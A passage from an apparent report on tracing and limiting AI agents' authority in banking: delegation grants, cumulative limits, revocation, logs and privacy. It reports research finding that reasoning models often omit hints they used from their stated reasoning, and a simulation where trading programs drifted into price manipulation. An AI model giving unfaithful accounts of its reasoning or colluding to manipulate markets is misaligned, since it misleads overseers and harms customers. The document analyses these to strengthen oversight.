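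*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link an AI agent to the person who authorised it. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, and uses three digital tokens. One identifies the person, another identifies the AI agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

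Suppose the invented bank's head of complaints wants an AI agent to pay refunds. In a system of this kind:

1. She logs in and signs a grant. It names the AI agent, permits refunds to existing customers, caps the total at £5,000 and expires at 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. The AI agent presents the grant and proof of its own identity to the payment system, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the refund fits the terms.
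3. If the AI agent gives some cases to a sub-agent, it issues a second grant containing only part of its own authority. This grant could permit refunds of up to £1,000 until Thursday, but it couldn't permit loans or last until Saturday.
4. The payment system logs each refund with the grant that allowed it and every grant above that one. An investigator can follow the chain from the refund to the head of complaints.
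5. If she cancels the first grant, the payment system refuses every later request that depends on it, including requests from sub-agents.

The terms of the grant have to be exact, but people give instructions in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest translating those instructions into access rules that a person can review. That is feasible for "refund up to £100 to anyone whose complaint we upheld", but much harder for "be generous to people we have let down", because the payment system can't test whether a refund is generous. The AI agent has to interpret that part, and the signature is no evidence that it interpreted it well.

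Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind consider longer chains of delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They describe tokens whose restrictions any holder can add to but nobody can remove. The head of complaints can't inspect every sub-agent's work, so the paper proposes that each AI agent check and vouch for the work immediately below it. It also proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an AI agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice a company would have to accept that liability. The paper is a design proposal, and nobody has yet shown that the design works in a bank.

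A valid grant also doesn't establish which model is running under the AI agent's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding two fingerprints to the agent's identity, one taken from the model itself and the other from the agent's normal behaviour. If someone swaps the model, the first fingerprint no longer matches, and the second may not either.

That could have helped in the van case. The developer's update would have changed the model's fingerprint, and the bank could have suspended the grant until it had retested the AI agent. But a bank that rents a model can't calculate the fingerprint itself, so it would have to trust the developer to publish it. The behavioural check needs less cooperation, but it might not detect that an agent had become slightly more willing to believe customers. Ramil and colleagues prove their security claims mathematically,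 but only under stated assumptions, and they designed the system for open markets where no one is in charge of registration. A bank can register its own AI agents, so it needs something much simpler.

A cancelled grant can also keep working for a while. If the payment system checks for cancelled grants every ten minutes, an AI agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day could make about 140 more before the cancellation takes effect. Checking before every payment prevents this, but it delays each payment and adds another system that can fail. Stephen T wants banks to set a maximum time for switching an AI agent off and to rehearse doing it. He also points out that an AI agent isn't off while any of its credentials, or those of its sub-agents, still work.

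### Ten payments of £900

Suppose the head of complaints has signed the £5,000 grant, and the AI agent divides ten cases among ten sub-agents. It gives each a grant for payments of up to £1,000, and each pays its customer £900. Every payment is within the sub-agent's limit, every sub-agent's grant is narrower than the agent's, and all the signatures are valid. But the bank has paid out £9,000, which is £4,000 more than the head of complaints authorised.

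Giving each sub-agent only a subset of the authority doesn't prevent this. That rule compares one sub-agent's grant with the original £5,000, but it never adds the ten grants together. To enforce the total, the payment system has to keep one running figure for the original grant and approve a payment only if

*amount already committed* + *new payment* ≤ £5,000

After five payments the total is £4,500. The sixth would bring the total to £5,400, so the system refuses it. Five customers get their refunds, and the other five cases go back to the head of complaints, who can sign a larger grant if she thinks they deserve one.

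Even this check can fail if all ten requests arrive in the same second. If the system reads the running total before it has recorded any of them, it checks each request as though nothing had been spent. The system therefore has to reserve the £900 when it approves a payment, much as a hotel reserves money on a guest's card at check-in.

The same failure can occur across payment channels. If five refunds go by bank transfer and five to customers' cards, and each channel keeps its own total, each will record £4,500 and approve all five. Stephen T warns that AI agents, and criminals who manipulate them, will use whichever channel has the weakest controls.

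The AI agent could instead split the money in advance and give each sub-agent a total of £500. The sub-agents wouldn't need to share a running total, and they could never spend more than £5,000 between them. But no sub-agent could pay a £900 refund, even though the original grant would cover five of them. Splitting the budget makes more sense when payments are small and predictable, or when the sub-agents work at different companies that can't easily share a running total.

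### How ready are developers and banks?

Developers disclose little that would help a bank trace what their AI agents do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and for 21 they found no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites. The products have changed since the researchers looked, and some developers may have controls they don't publish. A bank can't rely on those controls unless it knows about them, and it may only be able to find out through its contract with the developer.

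Surveys suggest that banks also have work to do. In May 2026 Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, published a survey of 230 US banking professionals. Asked which AI risks their institution was least prepared for, about 38% (87 people) chose reporting an AI failure to regulators and 34% (79 people) chose procedures for shutting a model down. Stephen T cites these figures in his response to the FSB to argue for tested shutdowns, but they don't show how many banks lack a way to turn an AI agent off. A bank could have a decent shutdown procedure and still consider it the weakest of its controls.

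In a Cloud Security Alliance survey from early 2026, only 28% of 285 IT and security professionals said their organisation could reliably trace an AI agent's actions to a person across all its systems. The respondents came from many industries. The survey's sponsor, Strata Identity, sells identity management software.

The Bank of England's survey has no such sponsor, but 凤凰网 points out that its figures are also self-reported by firms. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms in the survey called their cloud suppliers both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. A firm can cancel an AI agent's authority quickly, but it may hesitate if it has never practised working without the agent.

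None of these surveys included a check of logs. An examiner could learn more by choosing twenty payments at random and giving the bank an hour to say who authorised the AI agent behind each one, what the agent's limit was that day and which model it was using. A bank with a good register should pass this test easily, but a written policy alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### What a trace can prove

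Suppose the invented bank had perfect records of the van payment. An investigator could trace the £8,000 release to the AI agent's identity, the model version, and the grant that the head of fraud operations signed. She could rule out a stolen login and a forged limit. If the head of fraud operations later denied approving the £10,000 limit, his signature would be strong evidence against him.

The records would also show that the AI agent had acted within its authority, but not whether it should have released the money. The investigator couldn't tell from a signature whether the limit was careful or reckless, and would need a written record of the reasons for it. The bank could attach that record to the grant of authority, so that anyone who signs one must sign both.

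She might also look in the log for the AI agent's explanation of why it released the payment, but that may be unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and studied the cases where a model had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may do so more often, but an investigator should still treat an AI agent's stated reasons as a lead to check against what it looked up and did.

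Sometimes every AI system has been properly authorised and the harm comes from how several of them interact. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs that never communicated gradually began to manipulate prices by responding to one another. A perfect trace would lead from each program to a different person, who could truthfully say that she had authorised ordinary trading.

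The name at the top of the chain can also be misleading. Stephen T expects criminals to run AI agents under stolen or invented identities, so that the agent passes every check while its supposed principal doesn't exist. He also expects them to trick real customers into signing grants of authority that are far too broad. The trace would then correctly identify the victim as the person who authorised the payments, and her bank might cite it as a reason to refuse a refund.

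### Privacy and cost

A record that ties an AI agent's every act to a person also reveals what that person does. If Daniel's AI agent uses the same identifier at every shop, the shops could combine their data and learn most of what he buys. The certification scheme that Zhang and Xu propose for AI agents in customers' accounts would require data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the task needs, but this is in tension with the scheme's requirement for auditability.

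The grant itself can be traced without telling each shop who signed it. A shop only needs to know that a valid grant covers the purchase, so Daniel's AI agent could use a different identifier at each shop, and the company that issued the identifiers could connect them if a court ordered it to. The details of a decision are harder to keep private, because the bank could not learn that its AI agent asked the van buyer the wrong question unless it kept the conversation. It can restrict who reads such records and delete them when they are no longer needed, but it may need them for years, because people in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract.

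Staff have their own reason to object to naming an owner, because that person is easy to blame, including for decisions that her superiors forced on her. If she asked for three more analysts and her director refused, the record should include the refusal so that responsibility can be traced beyond her to the director.

Storing the logs costs little. At 50 kilobytes per decision, an AI agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day produces about a gigabyte of logs daily. Changing old payment systems costs far more, because many can check only an account and a password, not a grant of authority. The standards are also unsettled, so a bank that builds an elaborate system now may have to rebuild it. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agentic finance that will cover identity and delegated authority. The Paypers' *FCA outlines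 agentic AI expectations for UK firms* mentions a "policy sprint" for firms on the subject.

JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that controls should match the risk. An AI agent that summarises documents may need little more than an owner and a basic log. A small bank with a single AI agent probably doesn't need signed grants until that agent starts dealing with other companies.

Good records can also save money after something goes wrong. If the log records the model version and the checks behind each payment's release, an analyst can search for every payment the AI agent has released on a customer's word since the model was updated. One investigation then covers all those customers, including any who haven't yet noticed their money is gone.
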